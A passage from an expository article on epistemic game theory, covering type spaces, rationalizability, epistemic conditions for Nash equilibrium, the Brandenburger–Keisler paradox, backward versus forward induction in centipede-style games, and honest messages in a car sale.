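| 2 | β1 | u, r | 0 | 1 | yes | no |
| 3 | β2 | u, l | 0.4 | 0.2 | yes | no |
| 4 | β2 | u, r | 0.1 | 0.2 | yes | yes |
| 5 | β1 | d, l | 0.5 | 0 | no | yes |
| 6 | β1 | d, r | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 7 | β2 | d, l | 0.4 | 0.8 | no | no |
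| 8 | β2 | d, r | 0.1 | 0.8 | no | yes |

Ann's cells are {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8}. Bob's are {1, 5}, {2, 6}, {3, 7} and {4, 8}. The probability columns show the probability each player assigns to a world, given the cell that contains it.

Ann expects 0.9 · 3 = 2.7 from u and 0.1 from d, so she is rational at the worlds where she chooses u. If Bob is of type β1, he is certain that Ann chooses u and should choose l. If he is of type β2, he expects 0.6 from l and 0.8 from r, so he should choose r. At world 1 both players are rational, and Bob is certain that Ann is. But Ann assigns probability only 0.6 to Bob being rational, because within her cell he is rational only at worlds 1 and 4.

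That figure is why a type's distribution covers choices and types jointly. Ann assigns probability 0.9 to Bob choosing l and 0.5 to his being of type β1. Given only those two numbers, her probability that he is rational could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, because it also depends on which type makes which choice.

### The central theorem

A rational player never chooses a strictly dominated action. If Ann believes that Bob is rational, she can ignore his strictly dominated actions, and some of her own actions may then be strictly dominated in the smaller game. Repeatedly removing such actions until none remain is called iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies.

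An action can also be dominated by a mixed strategy, which selects among actions with fixed probabilities. Suppose one action yields 3 or 0 depending on what Bob does, another yields 0 or 3 in the same cases, and a third always yields 1. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the first two yields 1.5 on average whatever Bob does, so it strictly dominates the third.

The encyclopedia's example is a game with three actions each, Ann's payoffs first:

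| | Bob: l | Bob: c | Bob: r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: x | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: y | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Ann: z | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

For Bob, l strictly dominates r. Once r is eliminated, both x and y strictly dominate z for Ann. No remaining strategy is strictly dominated, so x, y, l and c survive.

The central theorem says that rationality and common belief in rationality allow exactly the surviving actions. It has two directions:

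1. In any type space, if the players are rational and commonly believe that they are, their actions survive the elimination.
2. For any finite game, some type space contains, for every combination of surviving actions, a world where the players choose it, are rational and commonly believe that they are.

The encyclopedia credits Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel (1987) and Tommy Tan and Sérgio Werlang (1988). Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce had independently proposed the closely related idea of rationalizable strategies in 1984.

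To prove the first direction, define levels for pairs of an action and a type:

- A pair is at level 1 if the action has the highest expected payoff given the type's beliefs.
- A pair is at level n + 1 if it is at level n and the type gives probability 1 to the other players' pairs being at level n.

Rationality and common belief in rationality hold when every player's pair is at every level. The proof shows by induction that the action in a level-n pair survives n rounds of elimination.

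A strictly dominated action is never a best response. If a mixed strategy has a higher payoff than an action s against everything the other players might do, it also has a higher expected payoff, whatever probabilities the player gives to their choices. The mixed strategy's expected payoff is an average over its actions, so at least one of them has a higher expected payoff than s.

An action in a level-1 pair is a best response to some belief, so it is not strictly dominated and survives the first round. Suppose that the claim holds for level n, and take a pair (s, t) at level n + 1. Type t gives positive probability only to level-n pairs, whose actions have survived n rounds. So s is a best response to a belief about surviving actions, and nothing strictly dominates it in the reduced game. Since (s, t) is also at level n, s has survived n rounds, and it survives the next one. In a finite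 game the elimination ends after finitely many rounds, which completes the proof. *Proof-theoretic Analysis of Rationality for Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets* derives the same direction from axioms, in a modal language with expressions for common belief and for the elimination.

### A type space for the three-by-three game

The encyclopedia's type space for this game has two types for Ann and three for Bob.

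| Type | Beliefs | Best actions (expected payoff) | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | (l, b1) ½; (c, b1) ½ | x, y (2) | all |
| a2 | (c, b1) ½; (r, b2) ½ | y, z (2) | 1 |
| b1 | (x, a1) ½; (y, a1) ½ | l, c (2) | all |
| b2 | (x, a1), (y, a1), (x, a2), (y, a2), ¼ each | l, c (2) | 1 |
| b3 | (x, a1) ½; (z, a2) ½ | l (3.5) | 2 |

For a2, z has an expected payoff of ½ · 4 = 2 and y has ½ · 3 + ½ · 1 = 2. The encyclopedia lists only z as rational for this type, but the tie doesn't affect the result, because a2 is eliminated at the next level for giving probability ½ to Bob choosing r, which is never rational. Type b2 is eliminated there too, because he gives probability ¼ to the pair (x, a2), and x has an expected payoff of only 0.5 for a2.

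Type b3 fails later, at level 3. He is certain that Ann is rational, since z is a best action for a2. But z is rational only for someone who gives r a probability of at least 4/11, and r is never rational for Bob. So b3 thinks it possible that Ann doubts his rationality.

After the elimination, only type a1, choosing x or y, and type b1, choosing l or c, remain. The type space corresponds to a model with 54 worlds. At four of these worlds, one for each remaining combination of choices, the players are rational and commonly believe that they are.

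Public announcements produce the same sequence. The initial model has nine worlds, one for each outcome, and each player knows only her own choice. Announcing that nobody has chosen an action she knows to be worse than some other action deletes the worlds with r. Repeating the announcement deletes those with z, and further repetitions delete nothing. As with the muddy children, the second announcement gives new information even though its wording is the same.

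### The second direction and its limits

The second direction requires the converse of the fact used above: an action that is a best response to no belief is strictly dominated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* proves this lemma for finite games, and *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* (Zoble 2025) adapts Pearce's argument for it to some infinite ones. Suppose s is never a best response. Define an auxiliary game where Ann's payoff is her gain over playing s, and an opponent's payoff is the negative of that gain. This game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of (possibly mixed) strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. Ann's gain in equilibrium is positive because s is not a best response to the opponent's strategy. The opponent can't lower her gain by switching, so her equilibrium strategy does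 better than s against every action and therefore strictly dominates it.

By the lemma, each surviving action is a best response to some belief about the other player's surviving actions. We can assign each surviving action a type that has this belief and expects each of the other player's actions to be paired with its assigned type. Each of these action-type pairs is rational and certain that the other player's pair is also one of them, so by induction they are all at every level. In the three-by-three game, four types are enough. If we name each type after its action, x expects l, l expects x, y expects c and c expects y.

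A given type space may contain fewer of these beliefs. If Ann has one type, certain that Bob chooses l, and Bob has one, certain that Ann chooses x, then only (x, l) is compatible with common belief in rationality. Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler write in *Fixed Points in Epistemic Game Theory* that, in general, common belief in rationality corresponds to Pearce's "best-response sets", in which each action is a best response to a belief about actions in the other players' sets. The surviving actions form the largest such set.

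The theorem also assumes that players regard the others' choices as independent of their own. Without this assumption, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma could be rational even though defection dominates it, because a player who thinks the other will match whatever she does expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

With three players, however, an undominated action may be rational only if a player can believe that the other two's choices are correlated. In an example from the encyclopedia, Charles chooses between x, y and z. Action x gives him 3 if Ann chooses u, and z gives him 3 if she chooses d. Action y gives him 2 if Ann and Bob choose u and l, or d and r. If he thinks these two combinations each have probability 1/2, his expected payoff is 2 from y and 1.5 from x or z. But if he thinks their choices are independent, and u has probability p, then y gives him at most twice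 the larger of p and 1 − p, while the better of x and z gives him three times the larger. So y is undominated, but it is rational only if he believes that Ann's and Bob's choices are correlated.

### Infinitely many actions

The proof of the first direction carries over to infinite games if one eliminates actions that are best responses to no belief, although the elimination may have to continue after infinitely many rounds. The second direction is harder. Zoble describes it as a contest between a defender and a challenger. The defender justifies an action by stating a belief to which it is a best response. The challenger picks an action that the belief allows and asks the defender to justify that, and so on. An action is rationalizable if the defender can always answer. But writing the answers into a single type requires choosing a belief for every action in advance, in a way regular enough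 for other types to assign probabilities to it.

With continuous payoffs and compact action spaces, such as closed and bounded intervals, every rationalizable action is compatible with rationality and common belief in rationality. Itai Arieli extended this theorem to spaces that are not compact. Zoble extends it to payoff functions that are limits of continuous ones on locally compact action spaces, such as the real line. For more complicated payoffs, whether the theorem holds depends on the axioms of set theory. Under the additional axiom of projective determinacy, it covers a much wider class of games. Under the continuum hypothesis, Zoble constructs a game with bounded payoffs in which a rationalizable action is incompatible with rationality and common belief in rationality. If the theorem held for every game with bounded payoffs on these spaces, every set of real numbers would be measurable,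 which contradicts the axiom of choice.

### What Nash equilibrium requires

Common belief in rationality need not lead to Nash equilibrium in the three-by-three game. Suppose Ann chooses x because she is certain that Bob will choose l, and Bob chooses c because he is certain that she will choose y. With the four types above, both choices are compatible with common belief in rationality. But (x, c) is not an equilibrium, because Ann would prefer y against c. Each player can explain the choice they expect from the other as rational, but both expect the wrong choice.

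In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) first show that if every player is rational, knows her own payoffs and knows what the others have chosen, the choices form a Nash equilibrium, because each is a best response to the rest. Knowing something here means correctly assigning it probability 1. The result does not require common knowledge.

The players also don't have to think each other rational. In one of their examples, both players get 2 if both choose H, 1 if both choose L, and 0 otherwise. Each player has three types, and a player's type determines their action.

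| Type | Action | Types of the other player, ½ each |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | H | H1, L1 |
| L1 | L | H1, L2 |
| L2 | L | L1, L2 |

When both players are of type L2, each is certain that the other chooses L, so choosing L is rational for both. But each gives probability ½ to the other being of type L1. That type expects H and L with equal probability, so H would give it an expected payoff of 1, yet it irrationally chooses L, which gives ½. The players are therefore in equilibrium even though neither is certain that the other is rational.

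In a simultaneous game, players normally can't see each other's choices, so Aumann and Brandenburger consider each player's conjecture, a probability distribution over what the others will do. In a two-player game, Ann's conjecture about Bob has the same form as a mixed strategy for Bob. On this view, players don't randomize, and the probabilities in a mixed equilibrium describe other players' uncertainty about what they will do.

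For two players, they prove that if both know the payoffs, both conjectures, and that both are rational, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Bob knows that Ann is rational, and he knows her payoffs and her conjecture about his action. Any action of hers to which his conjecture gives positive probability must therefore be a best response to her conjecture. The same holds with the roles reversed.

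The theorem concerns the players' conjectures, not their choices. In the coordination game with payoffs of 3 and 1, suppose it is known that Ann gives l probability ¼ and Bob gives u probability ¼. Both players are then indifferent, since each action has an expected payoff of ¾. The conjectures are in equilibrium, but Ann may choose u while Bob chooses r, and both then get nothing.

With three or more players, the conditions are stronger. The players need to know the payoffs and that everyone is rational, and they also need a common prior and common knowledge of their conjectures. One reason is that Ann and Bob may have different conjectures about Carol, but an equilibrium assigns her only one strategy. By Aumann's agreement theorem, a common prior and common knowledge of the conjectures remove such differences.

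Besides agreement, an equilibrium requires the players' choices to be independent. Ann's commonly known conjecture about Bob and Carol is the same whichever action she has chosen, so under the common prior her action carries no information about theirs. The same is true of each player, so all the players' choices are independent.

Aumann and Brandenburger show by examples that these conditions no longer guarantee an equilibrium if any one of them is simply dropped. They are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by chance without knowing much. It is harder to explain how players could come to know each other's choices or conjectures. Critics since Tan and Werlang have said that such knowledge conflicts with the idea of choosing simultaneously. Custom can give players this knowledge in a coordination game such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, but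 it is less clear how they would get it in a one-off game with strangers.

### The sale and cautious beliefs

Applied to the strategic form of the car sale, the central theorem excludes nothing, because nothing in that game is strictly dominated. Bob can even buy a car from a seller who offers it whatever its condition:

- He buys because he is certain that she offers only a sound car.
- The Ann he has in mind does so because she is certain that he will decline, which makes all her plans equally good.
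- The Bob she has in mind declines because he is certain that she offers the car in either case.
- The Ann that this Bob has in mind offers it in either case because she is certain that he will buy.

The last of these expects the first, so the beliefs form a loop, and all four are rational. But the second belief is fragile, because offering in either case is strictly better than Ann's other plans if she gives any probability to Bob's buying. That plan weakly dominates the others, meaning it never does worse and sometimes does better. Removing weakly dominated plans leaves only the offer in either case, and Bob then declines, because he would lose 1 on average by buying.

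This reasoning undermines itself. If Ann is certain that Bob will decline, her four plans are again equally good, and Bob has no reason to be sure which one she chose. Larry Samuelson showed in 1992 that the conflict is general. He proved that, for a two-by-two game, no model makes it common knowledge that players avoid iteratively weakly dominated actions while also leaving them unable to predict how others break ties.

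In 2008, Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler proposed a solution that lets a player hold a sequence of hypotheses, each infinitely more likely than the next. Ann's first hypothesis is that Bob will decline, and her second is that he will buy. The second breaks the tie left by the first, so she offers the car in either case. Bob expects this and declines, without having to treat her other plans as impossible. But their analysis requires a model that contains enough beliefs, and some collections of beliefs are impossible to complete.

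### The Brandenburger–Keisler paradox

The section on asymmetric information argued that Ann can't believe that Bob assumes the statement "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong." (An agent's assumption is the belief that implies all her other beliefs.) That argument relied on introspection. Brandenburger and Keisler's *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* gives a formal version that doesn't.

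In their models Ann and Bob each have a set of states. Each of Ann's states leads to the states of Bob's that she considers possible there, and vice versa. Every state leads to at least one other. Ann believes a set of Bob's states if it includes all those she considers possible, and assumes the set if it contains exactly those. "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong" then becomes the set D:

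```
x is in D   iff   no state of Bob's that x leads to leads back to x
```

At such a state, Ann considers possible only states of Bob in which his assumption excludes her actual state.

Suppose that at some state x Ann believes that Bob assumes D. Then if x leads to a state y, y leads to exactly the states in D.

1. If x is in D, take any y that x leads to. It leads to everything in D, including x. But since x is in D, y can't lead back to x.
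2. If x is not in D, some y that x leads to also leads back to x. But y leads only to states in D, so x is in D.

Both cases are contradictory, so there is no such x. A model with two states each shows how any attempt to build one fails.

| State | Leads to | |
|---|---|---|
| x1 (Ann) | y2 | in D |
| x2 (Ann) | y2 | not in D |
| y1 (Bob) | x1 | Bob assumes D |
| y2 (Bob) | x2 | Bob does not assume D |

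Bob assumes D at y1, so the statement "Bob assumes D" can be true. To make Ann believe it, we would have to redirect x1 or x2 to y1 alone. If we redirect x1, it leaves D because y1 leads back to it, so Bob at y1 no longer assumes D. If we redirect x2, it joins D because y1 doesn't lead back to it. Bob at y1 doesn't consider x2 possible, so he no longer assumes D in this case either.

A model is complete for a language if every statement in it about one player that is true at some state is assumed by the other player at some state. A statement for which this fails is a hole. Brandenburger and Keisler prove that every model has a hole at one of these six statements or the corresponding ones with the names swapped:

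- any tautology;
- Bob considers everything possible;
- Ann believes that Bob considers everything possible;
- Bob believes that Ann believes that Bob considers everything possible;
- Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong;
- Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

If there are no holes at the first four, D is not empty. If there is also no hole at the fifth, Bob assumes D at some state, and by the proof above, there is a hole at the sixth. All six are expressible in first-order logic, so no model is complete for its own first-order language. Players who can describe their situation as fully as the modeller does can formulate statements that none of them can assume.

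Holes arise only for some languages. A complete model is easy to construct for a first-order language that mentions only plain facts, provided that the sets of states are infinite and the vocabulary is at most countable. Complete models also exist for a richer language that has "and", "or", quantifiers, belief and assumption but lacks the negation needed to define D. Replacing assumption with belief also removes the impossibility. The universal models of probabilistic belief are unaffected, because they need a type for each probability distribution rather than for each definable set. Brandenburger and Keisler left open whether some logic can express rationality, have complete models for every game, and yield the standard solutions of game theory.

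Yamada treats the paradox as a case of a formula, "Bob assumes D", that can be true but that Ann can't believe. Like every unbelievable formula, it is equivalent to a Moore sentence about itself: Bob assumes D, and Ann doesn't believe that he does. But Ann can't believe it even without positive introspection, which is what usually makes a Moore sentence unbelievable. An agent whose beliefs are consistent but not introspective can believe "p, and I don't believe p". Suppose, for instance, that two worlds lead only to each other and p is true only at the second. At the first world, the agent considers only the second possible, where p is true and she doesn't believe it.

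If an ordinary formula φ is true at some world, an agent can also believe it. One can add a new world from which she considers only that world possible, and there she believes φ. This construction fails for "Bob assumes D", in the same way as redirecting x2. The world where Bob assumes D doesn't lead back to the new one, so the new world belongs to D. Bob doesn't consider the new world possible, so he no longer assumes D. Yamada also states a version for any number of agents. With three, Ann can't believe that Bob believes that Carol assumes the corresponding statement, that no chain of possibilities from Ann through Bob to Carol returns to where it started.

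## How players revise beliefs in sequential games

In a simultaneous game, each player needs only one set of beliefs. When players move in turn, a player may see a move she was certain nobody would make. Her revised beliefs can determine how the rest of the game goes, and much of the theory of sequential games is a dispute about what those beliefs may be.

### Game trees and backward induction

A tree represents a game of perfect information. Each node where the game continues belongs to one player, who knows all the earlier moves and chooses a branch. Each end of the tree has a payoff for every player. A player's strategy specifies a move at each of their nodes, including nodes that the strategy itself prevents play from reaching.

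The centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981, is the standard example. In the three-move version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses, Ann moves at v1, Bob at v2 and Ann again at v3, and each move is either "out", which ends the game, or "in" (Ann's payoffs first):

```
 v1: Ann ——in——▶ v2: Bob ——in——▶ v3: Ann ——in——▶ 3, 3
    |               |               |
   out             out             out
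    |               |               |
   1, 1            0, 2            4, 1
```

Backward induction solves the game from the end:

1. At v3, Ann gets 4 by going out and 3 by staying in, so she goes out.
2. At v2, Bob therefore gets 1 by going in and 2 by going out, so he goes out.
3. At v1, Ann therefore gets 0 by going in and 1 by going out, so she goes out.

Each player gets 1, although both would get 3 if neither went out. If Ann could commit in advance to staying in at v3, Bob would stay in too, but she cannot do that in this game.

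The three moves form a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that from any node onwards, neither player would gain by being the only one to change strategy. There may be several such equilibria if a player is indifferent between two moves, and *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) compares cautious ways of dealing with them. The theorems below assume that no such tie affects a choice.

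### Aumann's theorem

Aumann asked whether players must follow backward induction if it is common knowledge that they are rational. As *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) explains, he made the question precise using partition models like those in the last section, but with a whole strategy for each player at every world.

"Rational" has a weaker meaning here than in the last section. A player is rational at a node unless she knows that some other strategy would give her more from that node on. She is substantively rational if she is rational at all of her nodes, whether or not play reaches them.

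In *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995), Aumann proved that common knowledge of substantive rationality leads to the backward induction outcome. The proof works back from the end of the tree. In the centipede game, a rational Ann plans to go out at v3 whatever she believes about Bob. Bob knows she is rational, so he knows he would get only 1 by going in at v2 and so plans to go out. Ann knows all this, so she goes out at v1.

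This argument requires much less than common knowledge of rationality. Both players have to be rational, Bob has to know that Ann is rational, and Ann has to know that Bob is rational and that he knows she is. Cristina Bicchieri's *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* argues that backward induction in general doesn't require common knowledge of rationality, and that assuming such common knowledge makes the theory of the game inconsistent at some point in the game tree.

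### An unexpected move

The inconsistency appears as soon as Bob also knows what Ann knows. He can then repeat her reasoning and conclude that she will go out at v1. If she goes in instead, Bob can't keep all his beliefs. Either Ann is not rational, or she does not know that he is, or she does not know that he knows she is. In each case, rationality is not common knowledge at v2, although the argument for going out there seemed to rely on it. Bicchieri and Philip Reny raised this objection in 1988. Reny later argued that rationality can be common knowledge throughout a game only if the backward induction path passes through every node, which makes the game trivial.

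Bob's next move depends on which belief he gives up. Suppose he decides that Ann may be irrational and assigns probability p to her going in at v3. His expected payoff from going in is then 3p + (1 − p), which is more than 2 if p is above 1/2. Ann may anticipate this, and if she thinks the chance that he will go in is above 1/4, she does better to go in at v1 and hope to collect 4 at v3. A rational Ann therefore seems to have a reason to act irrationally at first.

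Binmore had questioned backward induction on such grounds in 1987. In a later reply to Aumann, he wrote that people now generally accepted his claim that rational players would not necessarily follow backward induction after someone departed from it.

Ann's trick is flawed, however, because if a rational Ann would go in, Bob has no reason to treat the move as a sign of irrationality. Aumann (1998) proved in *On the Centipede Game* that she goes out at once even if the players have common knowledge only of rationality at the nodes that play actually reaches. To see why in the three-move game, suppose that she goes in at v1. Bob knows that if he also went in, Ann would go out at v3 and leave him with 1, so he goes out and takes 2. Ann knows that he will, so by going in she chooses 0 over 1, which contradicts her rationality at v1.

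This does not settle what Bob should believe if Ann goes in anyway. Aumann's models describe what the players know before the game starts. They include plans for nodes that everyone knows play will not reach, but no player in them ever has to explain an unexpected move.

### Stalnaker's counterexample in five worlds

At a conference round table on backward induction in 1998, Aumann stated his theorem that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies the backward induction solution. Stalnaker then stated the opposite theorem, that it does not. *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* (Halpern, 2003) recounts this exchange and constructs a framework in which both theorems hold, because Aumann and Stalnaker interpret "if play reached this node" differently.

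His example has the same tree as the centipede game but different payoffs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists:

```
 v1: Ann ——in——▶ v2: Bob ——in——▶ v3: Ann ——in——▶ 3, 3
    |               |               |
   out             out             out
    |               |               |
   2, 2            1, 1            0, 0
```

The players' interests coincide, and under backward induction both go in at every node. The model has five worlds. Ann can distinguish all of them, and Bob can distinguish all but w2 and w3.

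| World | Ann at v1 | Bob at v2 | Ann at v3 | Payoffs | Bob's cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | out | out | in | 2, 2 | {w1} |
| w2 | in | out | in | 1, 1 | {w2, w3} |
| w3 | in | out | out | 1, 1 | {w2, w3} |
| w4 | in | in | in | 3, 3 | {w4} |
| w5 | in | in | out | 0, 0 | {w5} |

Partitions alone do not determine what the players would believe after a surprise, so the model also needs a selection function f. For a world w and a node v, f(w, v) is the world that would be actual if play reached v, including what the players would then know. It has to meet three conditions:

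- Play reaches v at f(w, v).
- If play already reaches v at w, then f(w, v) is w itself.
- From v onwards, the players' strategies at f(w, v) are the same as at w.

Suppose w1 is the actual world. If play reached v2, Ann would have gone in at v1, while Bob's plan to go out at v2 and Ann's plan to stay in at v3 would be unchanged. Only w2 fits this description, so f(w1, v2) = w2. If play reached v3, both players would have gone in and Ann would still plan to stay in, so f(w1, v3) = w4.

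On Stalnaker's interpretation, a player is substantively rational at w if, for each of her nodes v, her move at v is rational given what she knows at f(w, v). At w1 both players pass this test:

1. Play starts at v1, so f(w1, v1) = w1. Ann knows there that Bob would go out, so going in would give her 1. She gets 2 by going out, which is rational.
2. For v2, the relevant world is w2. Bob can't tell it from w3. He gets 1 by going out, while going in would give him 3 at w2 and 0 at w3. He doesn't know that going in is better, so going out is rational.
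3. For v3, the relevant world is w4. Ann gets 3 by staying in and would get 0 by going out, so staying in is rational.

Each player's cell at w1 contains only w1, so it is common knowledge there that both are substantively rational. Yet Ann goes out and both get 2, whereas backward induction would give them 3 each. The example also works with expected payoffs, as long as Bob gives w2 a probability of at most 1/3 when he can't tell it from w3.

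Aumann would instead judge Bob's plan for v2 by what Bob knows at w1. At w1, Bob knows that Ann would stay in at v3, so he knows that going in at v2 would give him 3 and going out only 1. His plan to go out is irrational, so rationality is not common knowledge at w1.

### The assumption in dispute

Halpern traces the difference to a fourth condition on the selection function. If a player considers a world possible at f(w, v), then at w she must also consider possible some world with the same strategies from v onwards. A surprise may then rule out ways the game could continue, but it can't introduce one that the player had previously excluded.

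The five-world model violates this condition. At w1 Bob is certain that Ann would stay in at v3. At w2, after her surprising first move, he considers w3 possible, where she goes out at v3 and gets 0 instead of 3. He now doubts that she will choose rationally later.

Halpern proves that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies backward induction once he adds the fourth condition. In his game, Bob is certain at the start that Ann would stay in at v3, because he knows that she is rational. By the fourth condition, her first move can't change this belief, so he plans to stay in at v2. Ann knows his plan, so she stays in at v1. Aumann's theorem is the special case in which a player's beliefs about the rest of the game don't change.

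Aumann and Stalnaker disagree about whether a surprising move may change beliefs about a player's future rationality. Either answer gives a consistent model, so the question cannot be settled from the definition of common knowledge. Stalnaker thought the answer depends on whether the surprised player regards the move as an isolated mistake or as evidence of how the other player is likely to behave. *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (2026) likewise allows players to treat past deviations as signs of intended future ones.

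The counterexample is more convincing as a proof than as an account of what Bob should think. If he saw Ann go in, the obvious explanation would be that she expected him to go in too, which would make her move the right one. The model excludes this explanation because Ann knows Bob's strategy at every world. At w2 and w3 she knows that he will go out, so her first move is already a mistake there. Bob's fear that she will make another is therefore not so strange.

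### Belief in future rationality

One response is to turn the idea behind the fourth condition into an explicit requirement on beliefs. *Belief in the opponentsʼ future rationality* (Perea, 2014) studies players who, whatever they have seen, believe that the others will choose rationally from then on. Under common belief in future rationality, they also always believe that the others believe this about their own opponents, and so on.

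Under common belief in future rationality, players need not believe anything in particular about past moves. If Ann goes in at v1 of the centipede game, Bob can treat it as a slip and still expect her to go out at v3. Her move contradicts nothing he has to believe, so Bicchieri and Reny's objection does not arise. In games of perfect information, the strategies that players can rationally choose under this condition are exactly the backward induction strategies.

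The drawback is that players never learn from experience. Ignoring one odd move is reasonable, but in a centipede game with a hundred moves, Bob might see Ann go in forty times and still have to expect her to go out at the next opportunity.

The requirement also depends on the order of unobserved moves, as Perea shows in *Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning* (2010). Suppose one of Ann's actions is strictly dominated. If she and Bob choose simultaneously, he has to believe that she avoids it. If she chooses first and he can't see her choice, he has the same information about it, but he may believe that she took the dominated action because her choice lies in the past.

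### Forward induction

Alternatively, a player can look for a good reason behind a surprising move. This is called forward induction, and the notion of strong belief makes it precise. A player who strongly believes that the others are rational keeps believing it until she sees something that no rational player could have done.

The two approaches can recommend different moves, as an example from Perea (2018), in *Tutorial on Epistemic Game Theory*, shows. (The players here are Ann and Bob.) Both want the job of painting a house. Each will whisper a price of 200, 300, 400 or 500 euros to the owner, who will hire the cheaper one and toss a coin if there is a tie. Before they do so, a colleague offers Ann 350 euros for a different job on the same day. If she accepts, Bob is the only bidder and gets 500. If she rejects the offer, and Bob learns that she has, their expected earnings are as follows,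 Ann's first:

| | Bob: 200 | Bob: 300 | Bob: 400 | Bob: 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: 200 | 100, 100 | 200, 0 | 200, 0 | 200, 0 |
| Ann: 300 | 0, 200 | 150, 150 | 300, 0 | 300, 0 |
| Ann: 400 | 0, 200 | 0, 300 | 200, 200 | 400, 0 |
| Ann: 500 | 0, 200 | 0, 300 | 0, 400 | 250, 250 |

Bob expects Ann to accept, but she rejects the offer. Under common belief in future rationality, he treats this as a mistake and considers only the payoff table. For both players, a mixed strategy that usually asks 400 and occasionally 200 strictly dominates asking 500. Once 500 is eliminated, a mixture of mostly 300 and sometimes 200 strictly dominates asking 400. With 400 also eliminated, asking 200 strictly dominates asking 300. Bob therefore expects Ann to ask 200, so he asks 200 too.

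If Bob strongly believes that she is rational, he looks for a reason why she would reject 350. In the table, she gets more than 350 only if she asks 400 while he asks 500. He concludes that she plans to ask 400 and thinks it at least 3/4 likely that he will ask 500. He therefore undercuts her by asking 300, which gives him 300, while asking 200 or 400 would give him only 200.

Each approach attributes an error to Ann. Rejecting the offer was rational only if she thought Bob might ask 500, which no rational Bob would do. He therefore can't believe both that she acted rationally and that she thinks he is rational. Under belief in future rationality, he keeps believing that she thinks he is rational, while under strong belief he keeps believing that she rejected the offer rationally. If Bob is unsure which error she made, he should ask 300 when he thinks it more likely than not that she rejected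 the offer deliberately.

Perea (2010) traces the difference to which plans the players eliminate. Rejecting the offer of 350 and then asking 200 earns Ann at most 200, so accepting strictly dominates this plan at the start. A player who reasons by forward induction still excludes the plan after Ann rejects the offer. A player who believes only in future rationality considers it possible again, because the 350 is no longer available and asking 200 may be the best Ann can do.

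Common strong belief in rationality, which Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi defined in 2002, extends the idea to higher levels. Whenever the moves so far allow it, a player believes that the others are rational, that they strongly believe in the others' rationality, and so on up to the highest level that fits those moves. The definition has to impose each level separately because, as *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* (2025) notes, strongly believing a statement does not guarantee strongly believing its consequences. For example, Bob might strongly believe that Ann is rational and thinks him rational. Once she rejects the offer, he has to give up that combined belief, and having held it does not require him to keep believing that she is rational.

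In the painting example, both approaches lead to the same visible result. Ann expects Bob to ask 200 or 300, so she accepts the 350. The approaches differ only in Bob's plan for a rejection that neither player expects.

Asheim (2022), in *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox*, notes that forward induction also leads to the backward induction outcome in all games of perfect information without relevant ties. In the centipede game, a rational Ann might go in at v1 because she expects Bob to go in, and plan to go out at v3. So if she goes in, Bob can still believe that she is rational. He concludes that she has misjudged him, and he goes out. In Halpern's game, the only rational reason to go in at v1 is to stay in at v3, so Bob goes in too, and the players get 3 each.

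When some moves are simultaneous, the visible result can differ. In a game that Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens discussed in 1986, Ann can end the game at once with 2 for each player, or go on to a simultaneous game:

| | Bob: l | Bob: r |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: u | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: d | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Ann can take a certain payoff of 2 or go on to a stage where she chooses u or d and Bob chooses l or r. Going on is rational for her only if she plans to choose u and gives l a probability of at least 2/3. Under forward induction, Bob infers this and chooses l, so Ann goes on and gets 3. Under common belief in future rationality, Bob may think that Ann went on by mistake, expect her to choose d, and choose r. If Ann expects him to choose r, she takes the 2.

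*An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction* (Balkenborg and Nagel, 2015) tested both kinds of reasoning in a game with an outside option. Forward induction predicted one result. Backward induction predicted another, assuming that players who declined the option would choose the more obvious and less risky equilibrium, and this prediction fitted the choices much better. Fairness and limited depth of reasoning also seemed to matter, so the result counts against forward induction as a prediction of what people do, but it doesn't show that the participants reasoned by backward induction.

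## Messages and disclosure in games

In Kohlberg and Mertens's game, Bob could learn something from Ann's decision to play on because she gave up a certain 2 by doing so. But she gives up nothing by telling him that her car is sound. She gains 2 by selling a sound car at 7 and 6 by selling a faulty one, so she would like him to believe her whether or not the car is sound.

Before she speaks, Bob gives the car a probability of 1/2 of being sound, and to buy at 7 he needs at least 5/8. (At exactly 5/8 he is indifferent, and we can assume that he then buys.)

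### How honest Ann has to be

If Bob bought whenever he heard "sound", every type of Ann would say "sound". He would then learn nothing from the word and would lose 1 on average by buying. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a general form of this for a model in which every type of sender wants the receiver to cooperate more. If one message brought more cooperation than another, every type would send it, so in equilibrium no message carries information.

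But some people tell the truth even when it loses them a sale. Let t be the probability that Ann is honest, whatever the condition of her car, and assume that a dishonest Ann always says "sound". Bob hears "sound" from every owner of a sound car and from the dishonest owners of faulty ones:

```
P(sound | Ann says "sound")  =  ½ / (½ + ½(1 − t))  =  1/(2 − t)
```

This is at least 5/8 when t is at least 2/5.

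| t | Probability that the car is sound, given her word | Bob's expected payoff from buying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −1 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | −0.56 |
| 0.4 | 0.625 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

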